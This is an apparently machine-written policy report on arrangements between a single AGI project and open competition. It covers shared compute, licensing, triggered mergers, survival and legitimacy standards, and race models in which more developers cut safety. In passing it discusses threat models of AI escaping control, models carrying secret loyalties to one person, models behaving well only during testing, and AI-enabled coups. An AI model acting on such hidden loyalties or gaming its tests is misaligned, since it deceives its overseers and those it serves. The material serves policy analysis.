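# Intermediate Degrees of Centralization between One AGI Project and Open Competition

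## What can be centralized, and the range between one project and many

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and the question of who should build it has moved from research circles into official reports. People usually frame this as a choice between one project and many. One project means that a single organization, public or private, is the only one allowed to build the most capable AI. Many projects means open competition, with no special limits on who enters, how fast they develop AI or how large their models are. Intermediate arrangements centralize some functions of AI development and leave others to competitors. For example, rival companies might pool their safety research but continue to train and sell their own models. Any arrangement in this range can fail by letting humanity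 lose control of AI or by giving control of it to people whom nobody can hold to account.

A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models at or near the most capable current level. In late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly qualify. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements, lists flagship releases from all three between 9 and 18 November. The lead changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard, nevertheless described a two-way race between Anthropic and OpenAI, with the two level on model ability.

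It is less clear which other developers to count. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi-language daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 models from the four big American developers between January and mid-November, 7 of them from Meta. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen4-Max in the same fortnight as the American flagships. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that these are only about four months behind the closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If four months behind counts as near the frontier, there are well over three frontier developers. A government that wanted to license frontier developers would have to decide where to draw this line, and its decision would have legal consequences for developers on either side.

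### Six functions that need not go together

At least six things can be centralized: compute, ownership of the developers, training runs, safety research, approval of new models, and sales to users. One body can take over any of these while competitors keep the rest.

Ownership combines a claim on a company's profits with a right to decide what the company does. A developer can sell the claim on profits and keep control by issuing non-voting stock, as Anthropic has done.

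Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run AI. It is Anthropic's largest expense, at $8.95 billion including other infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google and Amazon, which also sell their own AI models. So rivals can already train separate models in the same company's data centers.

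Control of the compute used to train models can become control of training itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how this could happen under the Defense Production Act, the American law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The act appears to let the president control how suppliers distribute essential materials and services. If the government used that power to claim the necessary chips for its own project, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, even though AI companies would remain private and independent on paper. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts. Even if the legal theory fails, the example is useful because it distinguishes centralizing training from nationalizing companies, which people tend to conflate.

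Safety research is easier to pool without centralizing other functions. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary from AI Central, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share testing protocols and take part in joint evaluations while competing for the same customers. It objects that testing protocols also influence which models reach the market and when, so a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model clears it. Pooling safety research can therefore also centralize a little of the control over model releases.

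The right to approve a model differs from the right to be told about it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic in the training run) and to disclose the results of their safety tests, but the companies still decided whether to train the model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a much stronger control for a government project, in which Congress would empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of each new model. Congress could also give such a board authority over several competing companies.

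Companies can still compete to sell AI to users even when all the earlier stages of development have merged into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a single project whose models many companies could fine-tune, or train further for particular uses. Those companies would then compete to sell access.

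### The two endpoints

The best-known call for centralizing AGI development came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. The commission sets a high bar for AGI, which it defines as systems that are as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

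The specific steps under the recommendation are less centralizing than its name suggests. The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and funding for "leading" AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked for a "DX rating", a defense priority under which suppliers must fill the program's orders ahead of others. Neither step would merge any companies or forbid anyone to compete. Read literally, the Commission's program could consist of several rival laboratories racing one another with generous federal contracts.

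Hastings-Woodhouse describes the fully centralized endpoint, in which the United States government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise, and asks only what would make it less dangerous. Besides the board, her answers include thresholds at which work must halt and protected channels for staff to dissent. Such a project performs all six functions within one organization, so any check on it has to come from its own design or from the rest of the government.

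Centralizing AGI development into one project would do so only within some border. Forethought's researchers, for example, consider a single *Western* project, which would presumably exist alongside a Chinese one. They expect that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among Western companies, but they could not tell whether it would ease or intensify the race with China. They are quite uncertain overall, but their best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

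At the other end of the range is open competition, where any number of developers may build frontier AI, subject only to the laws that bind every business. The United States moved close to this in January 2025, when the incoming administration reversed Biden's order, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. The country has since moved slightly away from open competition, at least at state level. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reported that New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, starting in January 2027.

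Developers may be free to enter the market but unable to afford it. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak. Costs on that scale could eventually leave room for only one developer, even without a rule against others.

### Six arrangements in between

Six intermediate arrangements recur in proposals and in practice.

- In a safety consortium, competitors pool safety research, testing or information about incidents.
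- In a pacing agreement, they commit to limit how fast they raise their models' capabilities.
- Under licensing, a public authority allows only a few developers to work at the frontier.
- Under shared public compute, competing teams train on chips that a public body owns and allocates.
- With a shared base model, one organization trains the underlying model and many companies adapt and sell it.
- In a triggered merger, developers stay separate until someone judges that a condition set in advance has been met, such as a dangerous capability. They then combine, because they promised to or because a government orders it.

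The table places these between the two endpoints. "Separate" means that each developer performs the function for itself.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Compute | Training runs | Safety research | Approval of new models | Sale to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Each developer | Competing sellers |
| Safety consortium | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared | Each developer | Competing sellers |
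| Pacing agreement | Separate | Separate, perhaps capped | Separate, under a joint limit | Separate | Each developer, within the limit | Competing sellers |
| Licensing a few developers | Separate | Separate | Separate, licensees only | Separate | Licensing authority | Competing licensees |
| Shared public compute | Separate | Shared | Separate | Separate | Each developer | Competing sellers |
| Shared base model | Separate sellers, one base developer | Shared for the base model | One base run, separate fine-tuning | Mostly the base developer | Base developer | Competing sellers |
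| Triggered merger | Separate, then joint | Separate, then joint | Separate, then joint | Separate, then joint | Each developer, then the merged project | Competing, then one seller |
| Single project | One owner | One pool | One program | One program | One body | One seller, or none |

The order of the rows is rough. Nobody can say in general whether sharing compute centralizes more than licensing does, because they affect different columns, and the details of a real scheme could move it up or down several rows. For example, a public computing center that provides chips on request is a utility, but if its managers may refuse chips to projects they think reckless, they have much of the power of a licensing authority.

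The triggered merger is also unusual because its position on this range changes over time. It looks like open competition plus a contract until the trigger, and afterwards it may be hard to distinguish from a single project.

The arrangements also differ in how much one company can do alone. A developer can let outside testers into its offices without asking its rivals, but slowing down alone is harder, at least for a company that fears falling behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

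### Separate companies with the same investors, suppliers and regulators

The table depends on being able to tell whether two developers are separate. Today's frontier developers are separate companies with separate managements, but their finances and supply chains overlap in many places.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon's share could reach 23.6% if it waived a cap on converting its loans into stock. Amazon also invested $50 billion in OpenAI and owns roughly 5% of it, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The chipmaker Nvidia put $30 billion into the same OpenAI funding round, according to OpenAI's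 *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft both bought Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central, though that figure may predate the new shares OpenAI sold in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia thus each own part of two rivals, and Google owns part of a company that competes with its own Gemini models.

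These owners have little formal say, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by strategic business partners. The co-founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. The suppliers have more practical leverage. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Anthropic told investors that these companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

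AI Central argues that the equity ties align the companies' incentives without any agreement between them. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, instead sees the stakes as hedges by technology giants against the failure of their own AI work, and suspects that they stay below controlling size only because control would raise red flags. The companies' conduct gives some reason to doubt how far this alignment goes. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by a fifth in September, according to Yeni Şafak, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released twelve models in the six weeks to 18 November. If any common owner hoped to reduce this competition, it has had little success so far on prices or the pace of releases. Less visible effects, such as a supplier learning about a rival's plans, would not show up in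 release dates.

Asking who outside a laboratory could stop its next training run may be more informative than counting shares. Anthropic's large corporate shareholders could not do so by voting. Regulators might come to have that power, but so far they mostly test and enforce. By AI Central's count, the federal AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, has tested frontier models more than 40 times, often before their release, and New York's new unit will apply one state's law to every developer the law covers. Cloud companies come closest to having the power to stop a training run. Anthropic warned investors that these companies may put their own need for compute, or that of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's. The industry therefore already bears some resemblance to the shared-compute row of the table, except that the compute is controlled by private companies with their own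 models to sell.

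## The survival standard and the legitimacy standard

A cloud company that refused to rent chips for a reckless training run might prevent a disaster. But nobody elected its managers, and the developer might have nowhere to appeal. People who disagree about such a refusal often apply different standards. Under the survival standard, an arrangement is better the more it lowers the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control to AI. Under the legitimacy standard, it is better the more the people with power over AI gained it lawfully, answer to others for how they use it, face real challenge and share it fairly.

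Both definitions are too general to apply directly to a licensing scheme or a merger. The table breaks each into four questions, with an example of what would justify a clear yes.

| Standard | Question | What would justify a clear yes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Does it reduce racing? | A developer can delay a model for safety tests without losing its place to a rival |
| Survival | Does it allow a pause at the critical time? | Someone can halt the most dangerous work at every leading project, and quickly |
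| Survival | Does it secure model weights? | Even a foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal them from any project |
| Survival | Does it limit the number of dangerous attempts? | Fewer training runs that could end in disaster go ahead, and outsiders check each one first |
| Legitimacy | Was authority lawfully conferred? | A law, treaty or contract covers the power that the decision-makers actually use |
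| Legitimacy | Can others contest and withdraw it? | Courts, legislatures or rivals can overrule the decision-makers, even after AGI exists |
| Legitimacy | Is access to AI broad? | Outsiders can use models close to the best, on similar terms, and build on them |
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders and other countries have a voice? | People who bear the risk can influence decisions and share in the gains |

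For many real arrangements, the answer will be only a partial yes. It also depends on what the arrangement is compared with. Licensing might reduce racing compared with open competition, but not compared with a strict safety law that already binds every developer. Open competition is the most natural baseline because it is closest to what exists now.

### The survival questions

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list qualities that people with very different politics should want from AI policy if machines far more capable than humans were coming. The three would judge a path of AI development partly by how much quality-adjusted effort it would devote to safety. They want safety techniques that work without excessive cost or delay, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. The degree of centralization mostly affects those conditions.

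A developer in a race has reason to cut safety research, skip delays for testing and avoid control methods that make its models slower or weaker. But competition can also encourage safety. As Forethought points out, rivals may scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because customers will notice a chatbot that insults them but are unlikely to notice a model that behaves well only during testing.

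Forethought places the critical time for a pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens everyone's existence and safety work is worth the most. A developer can pause then if it has a large enough lead, if its rivals also stop, or if someone has the authority to stop them all. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related quality, "conditional stabilization", which means that someone can take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophe. Their examples are a single world authority, intensive global surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. They want these options available if needed, but whoever holds such powers in reserve is already very powerful.

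Model weights are the files that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to strip out its safeguards. Theft also shortens the victim's lead, leaving the developer less time to pause.

Each additional attempt to build AGI can raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose each project that builds AGI has a 5% chance of producing a system that escapes control, and one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 5% with one project and about 23% with five, if their failures are independent. The 5% is only an illustration, and independence is doubtful because developers who use similar methods will probably make similar mistakes. If all five projects succeed or fail together, the risk stays at 5%.

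The argument also assumes that safe AI systems could not contain a dangerous one. If they could, an extra project might lower the risk, since its system could help to stop a rival's, or its researchers could find a safe method and share it. People will therefore want few attempts if they think attack is much easier than defense, and will care less about the number if they think the opposite. Either way, the number of risky training runs matters more than the number of organizations, and one project that does five such runs is no safer than five projects that do one each.

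Neither standard measures what people lose by waiting for AGI. Bostrom and colleagues, who do consider this loss, want progress to come soon enough for people alive today to benefit, perhaps through medicine that greatly extends their lives. An arrangement that prevented AGI forever could do very well on the survival questions, but many people would consider it a terrible outcome.

### The legitimacy questions

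Lawful authority has to cover the power actually being used. Company law gives a board the right to run a business. If the company's AI let it dominate an economy or a state, the board would hold political power under rules that nobody wrote for that purpose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, gives this as a reason to prefer a government-led project to a private one. It adds that a company's largest shareholders probably represent a small fraction of society. A government project's legal authority would also be doubtful if it relied on the disputed use of the Defense Production Act to claim chips.

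Power that was lawful at the start can become impossible to take back. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the constitutional ideas of separated powers and federalism to AI in general, proposing that people, the state, companies and the AI systems themselves check one another. For an AGI project, the same idea would mean that several bodies keep power that does not depend on the project. Forethought's 2026 note suggests a time limit, with a binding promise to renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. A time limit helps only if someone can enforce it, and by the time it expires the project might have far more capable AI than anyone trying to do so.

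Access is broader than the right to buy a product. Databricks co-founder Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, separates who gets to use AI from who gets to build it and who gets to decide. He mentions the criticism Anthropic received in 2026 for a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Those users had access as customers but not as builders. A merged project could sell its models cheaply to everyone while leaving nobody else able to make one.

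Bostrom and colleagues explain why outsiders have a claim to the benefits of superintelligent AI. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears her share of the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefits. They would extend this into a general principle that people exposed to risk by someone else's activity should be compensated. But the girl could receive a generous payment and still have no say in whether anyone takes the risk.

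They also have a more self-interested argument for spreading power widely. Most people would rather be certain of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI first, most people should now want an arrangement that leaves everyone some power.

Who should have a say is controversial. Forethought's 2026 note favors a coalition of democracies over a body in which every country votes. Its main reason is that the United States would not give up that much power, so a push for global democracy might end with an American project and no partners. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared project. The survey asked people about their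 own governments, so it is weak evidence of how their delegates would vote in a world body.

The note also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from there to all 8 billion people gains less than two more. This may be a fair way to measure the diversity of views, but it does not answer the objection of the girl in Azerbaijan, who bears the same risk however many other people have a vote. The note's proposal partly meets the legitimacy standard, since countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but authoritarian ones would have little formal power.

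### One Western project or several

Forethought's 2024 comparison of a single Western AGI project with several addresses most of these questions, covering racing, information security and power concentration. Its researchers call it a rough note and ask for disagreement.

Merging the Western projects removes the race between Western companies, but the gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could restrain separate projects. The right comparison for a merged project may therefore be well-regulated competitors who sometimes push each other toward safety.

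The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could speed up the American project and enlarge its lead, which would reduce its need to race and leave more time to slow down later. But China might centralize in response, perhaps more efficiently, and a single project might bring more bureaucracy and less innovation. Centralizing could also provoke China to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. If a government justifies the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders will find it harder to stop at the critical moment, even if their lead is large enough to allow it.

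On information security, one project has fewer systems to defend, could use the government's best protections, and could spend more on defense than any one of several smaller projects. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract more serious attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with a project's size, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones together. The government could also provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

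Forethought's researchers conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would try harder. They expect the extra protection to do more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive.

Securing several projects is harder than Forethought's discussion suggests, because a thief needs to break into only one of them to get a frontier model. If a single project has a 50% chance of losing its weights, three projects with independent defenses match that overall risk only if each keeps its own chance down to about 21%. This calculation overstates the difference if the projects are unequal, since a model stolen from a laggard is worth less, but each project would still need considerably better security than a single project would. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why the government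 could not provide this, but they say they are not security experts.

### The coup argument against a single project

Forethought's researchers lean against centralization mainly because it could concentrate power. Part of their worry is that a single project, unlike competing companies, would not have to sell good models soon and cheaply. The more extreme worry is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country.

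People who seize power have usually needed many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. AI that replaced enough of these helpers would remove their chance to refuse. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or from wider elites.

A single project would make this easier in three ways, according to Forethought's comparison.

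- It could keep its best systems to itself, because no rival would have similar ones and no competitor would force it to sell them.
- Its leaders could more easily install secret loyalties, meaning that a model covertly serves a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. Fewer independent experts would have the skill to detect this.
- It would be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can work more closely with one project than with five. Two centers of power that might have checked each other would become nearly one.

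Forethought's 2026 note describes how this could extend to the whole world. Someone must decide whom the first AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and any changes to the rules. If the AGI then rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the board would control abilities far beyond anyone else's. The project might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. The law that created the project would then restrain it only if the project chose to obey. The note calls this scenario speculative, and the scenario's likelihood depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the improvement is.

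According to the note, a private company is less likely to turn into a world government because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no such authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or cut off chip-making equipment. The note therefore favors a project that several governments control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. This does not contradict the 2024 comparison, because the note considers only which features become more desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and does not claim that such a project is desirable overall.

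A single project could have internal checks. For example, many companies could sell access to its models, and the law could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertisements or invest in media companies. Forethought's researchers reply that a competitor must sell its best model to survive, while a single project would do so only because of a policy it could later reverse. This reply is strong once the project is powerful enough to ignore the legislature, and weaker before then.

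The coup argument matters most if AI does what its owners want. People who expect AGI to escape human control will worry less about which humans command it. But the two dangers can arise together, because a group that gives AI systems enough power to take over a state has to trust those systems to hand control to the group afterwards.

### What would change Forethought's verdict

Forethought's researchers said that they could easily be wrong. They would reconsider if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation could not restrain racing among several Western projects, or if China did not speed up in response to a merger. They would also reconsider if there were a convincing way to stop a single project from abusing its power, if evidence showed that good versions of a single project are more achievable than good versions of several, or if centralization proved inevitable.

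The most important condition is probably their estimate of the danger from AI itself. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that many others put it higher. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Someone who puts the chance at 50%, and thinks merging would reduce it substantially, could accept the rest of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

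The claim about regulation has weakened since they published it in December 2024. They thought regulating the bad effects of Western racing was "pretty feasible." Biden's executive order on AI was revoked the next month, and although state laws such as New York's make up for some of the loss, the United States is now further from the well-regulated competition in their comparison.

They also think that the difference between good and bad versions of either option matters more than the number of projects. This is a reason to look at the arrangements in between. They suggest two: a single project that does only the initial training and safety testing, and several projects that need a central body's approval to train much more capable models.

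### Three hard cases

A dictatorship could build superintelligent AI, never lose control of it, and rule permanently without anyone dying as a result. This outcome would meet the survival standard, because humanity would survive and at least one human would remain in control. The dictator's subjects might even live well. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of its output could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people might pay that. But the subjects could not remove the ruler, and they could do nothing if the payments stopped.

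Some writers would call a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe and count it under survival. Keeping it separate is clearer, because otherwise an arrangement could score badly on "survival" without putting anyone's life at risk.

An elected government could run a reckless AGI project under a law passed by its legislature, with courts able to review the project and voters able to replace the leaders. The project would do well on lawful authority and fairly well on contestation, but badly on survival. Its legitimacy would also be weaker than it first looks. Voters can accept risks for themselves, but they have no obvious right to accept them for the girl in Azerbaijan. Elections also come every few years, while the project may pass from human-level to superintelligent AI in much less time. In that case, voters could use their right to withdraw power only after the decision that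 mattered.

The third case is a private cartel. Suppose the leading developers secretly agree to delay their most dangerous models for a year, and this reduces the risk. The cartel passes the survival standard but falls short on legitimacy, because no law gave it authority, customers do not know what it has decided, and smaller developers have no voice. Yet it is much easier to undo than the dictatorship, because a member can leave, an employee can expose it, or a court can break it up. Its members also restrict only their own products. Publishing the agreement and letting a regulator review it would fix many of the cartel's problems, possibly without losing the safety benefit.

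### Does legitimacy matter in itself?

One view is that legitimacy matters only because it helps people survive. Legitimate institutions hear objections, so they notice mistakes sooner, and they provoke less resistance. Forethought's 2026 note warns that countries facing a project that might rule the world could steal its weights, cut corners on their own safety work or launch military strikes to stop it. Giving those countries benefits and believable assurances would therefore be safer as well as fairer. People who hold this view can add that legitimacy has no value if humanity goes extinct.

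This view runs into difficulty if legitimacy stops being useful. Bostrom and colleagues consider political participation, which people defend partly because many minds know more than a few, and partly because it ensures that decisions reflect many interests. A superintelligent AI might know more than all the voters together, and might infer what they want from their behavior. Both defenses would then fail, and someone who values legitimacy only for its usefulness would have no reason to keep holding elections. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether participation would still be valuable in itself or would come to seem "quaint and perverse".

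On the other view, something is wrong with living at another person's mercy even if that person is kind. This explains why the safe dictatorship troubles people who are sure that its subjects would be comfortable, and why the girl in Azerbaijan has a complaint even if the gamble taken on her behalf succeeds. Forethought's comparison uses both kinds of reason, describing power concentration as unfair and as likely to leave humanity worse at reflecting together and exploring different futures. People who hold this view have difficulty saying how much extra risk of extinction people should accept for a say in the matter. Most would accept some, but not an unlimited amount.

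The two sides will agree about most arrangements, because secrecy and unchecked power usually increase the danger as well. They disagree about the safe dictatorship, and would disagree about any competent project that asked for permanent power in exchange for safety.

Advanced AI could also make legitimacy harder to recognize. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If one existed, a referendum approving a project would be weak evidence of its legitimacy. They suggest that consent might count only when the person giving it has a qualified AI adviser of their own. The adviser would have to be independent of the persuader's owner, which would be difficult to arrange if only one project had capable AI.

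Speed raises a similar problem. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to decide quickly and impose decisions worldwide, which leaves little room for courts, legislatures and foreign governments to object. But they accept the alternative of slowing AI development until ordinary deliberation can keep up. An arrangement that could pause development would then improve legitimacy as well as the odds of survival, if those institutions used the time to deliberate.

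## How the number of competing developers affects the risk of disaster

Adding another AGI developer can raise the risk of disaster because rivals skimp on safety to get ahead of one another. Even if nobody is racing, it adds another chance of a fatal mistake. But developers sometimes copy each other's precautions, and one project's safe AI might help contain another's dangerous one. Researchers have modeled the race for more than a decade, but most of their models have only two competitors, so they are more useful for understanding why racing is dangerous than for estimating how many developers are too many.

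### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model with any number of competitors, and much of the later work builds on it.

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The number of teams is n.
2. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
3. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
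4. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
5. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk.
6. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

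The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference in skill between the strongest and weakest possible teams. If µ is 3, that difference is three times the gain from dropping every precaution.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

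Suppose every team has the same safety level, s, and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of a rival is worth an extra se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ and the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the two are equal, at s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

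Adding teams increases the risk of disaster because a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. Each of five evenly matched teams has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its own skimping on safety can hurt it only if it wins. Yet skimping improves its chance of winning as much as it would with two teams.

If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Each extra team adds less risk than the one before. A lone team would choose complete safety because it has no rivals. This makes a single project look too safe, because rivalry is the only cause of unsafe behavior in the model. It leaves out impatience, incompetence, not knowing which precautions work and all other causes.

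The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging. If the simplest version of the model is right, developers who stay separate but have a stake in each other's success could get much of the safety benefit of a merger. Investors shared by today's developers might have a similar effect, but only if the investors, rather than the managers, decided how hard to race.

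### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know every team's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 3 | Five teams, µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
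| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% |

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are more careful because they expect to win and can give up some of their advantage for safety, while weak teams take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to be less safe by more than the lead, which is not worth the risk if the lead is large. The leader can therefore set its safety level at its lead divided by the teams' enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

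In this model, the race is generally more dangerous when teams know more, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

More teams can also make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, the formulas give a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues do not think this is much use in practice, since anyone who split up a team would have to stop the parts from remembering each other's capabilities.

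Today's developers publish test scores for their models, so they know a good deal about each other's released systems and less about unreleased ones. Their situation is probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. The lead at the frontier is small and changes often, which is the most dangerous kind of lead in the model.

### Luck, and the chance to respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous technology, but luck also matters, so a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness." If decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states are careful. If it is high, a tiny advantage settles the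 race, so both have a strong reason to be reckless.

Luck also changes how sharing information affects safety. When states learn each other's capabilities, both can relax if the gap is wide, but both cut corners if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, meaning that small leads strongly affect who wins. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when decisiveness exceeds 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. The earlier warning about sharing information may therefore apply only to very decisive races.

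They also consider the case where the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own caution reduces only part of the risk but still slows it down. If enmity is at its maximum, both states' tests count equally, and neither state knows its capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's tests counted.

The danger of a laggard being far behind depends on how hostile the competitors are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. A government that limited the number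 of developers to widen the leader's lead would therefore need to know how desperate the others would become.

Competition can also reduce or cancel the benefits of better safety techniques. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Trager, Emery-Xu and three co-authors. Suppose a breakthrough lets every company make its AI safer with little loss of performance. Each company can keep the same performance and run less risk, or accept the old risk and build something more powerful. Rivalry pushes companies toward the more powerful system, and in some cases this cancels the whole safety benefit. Similarly, some drivers go faster because they are wearing seat belts, but they usually keep part of the benefit.

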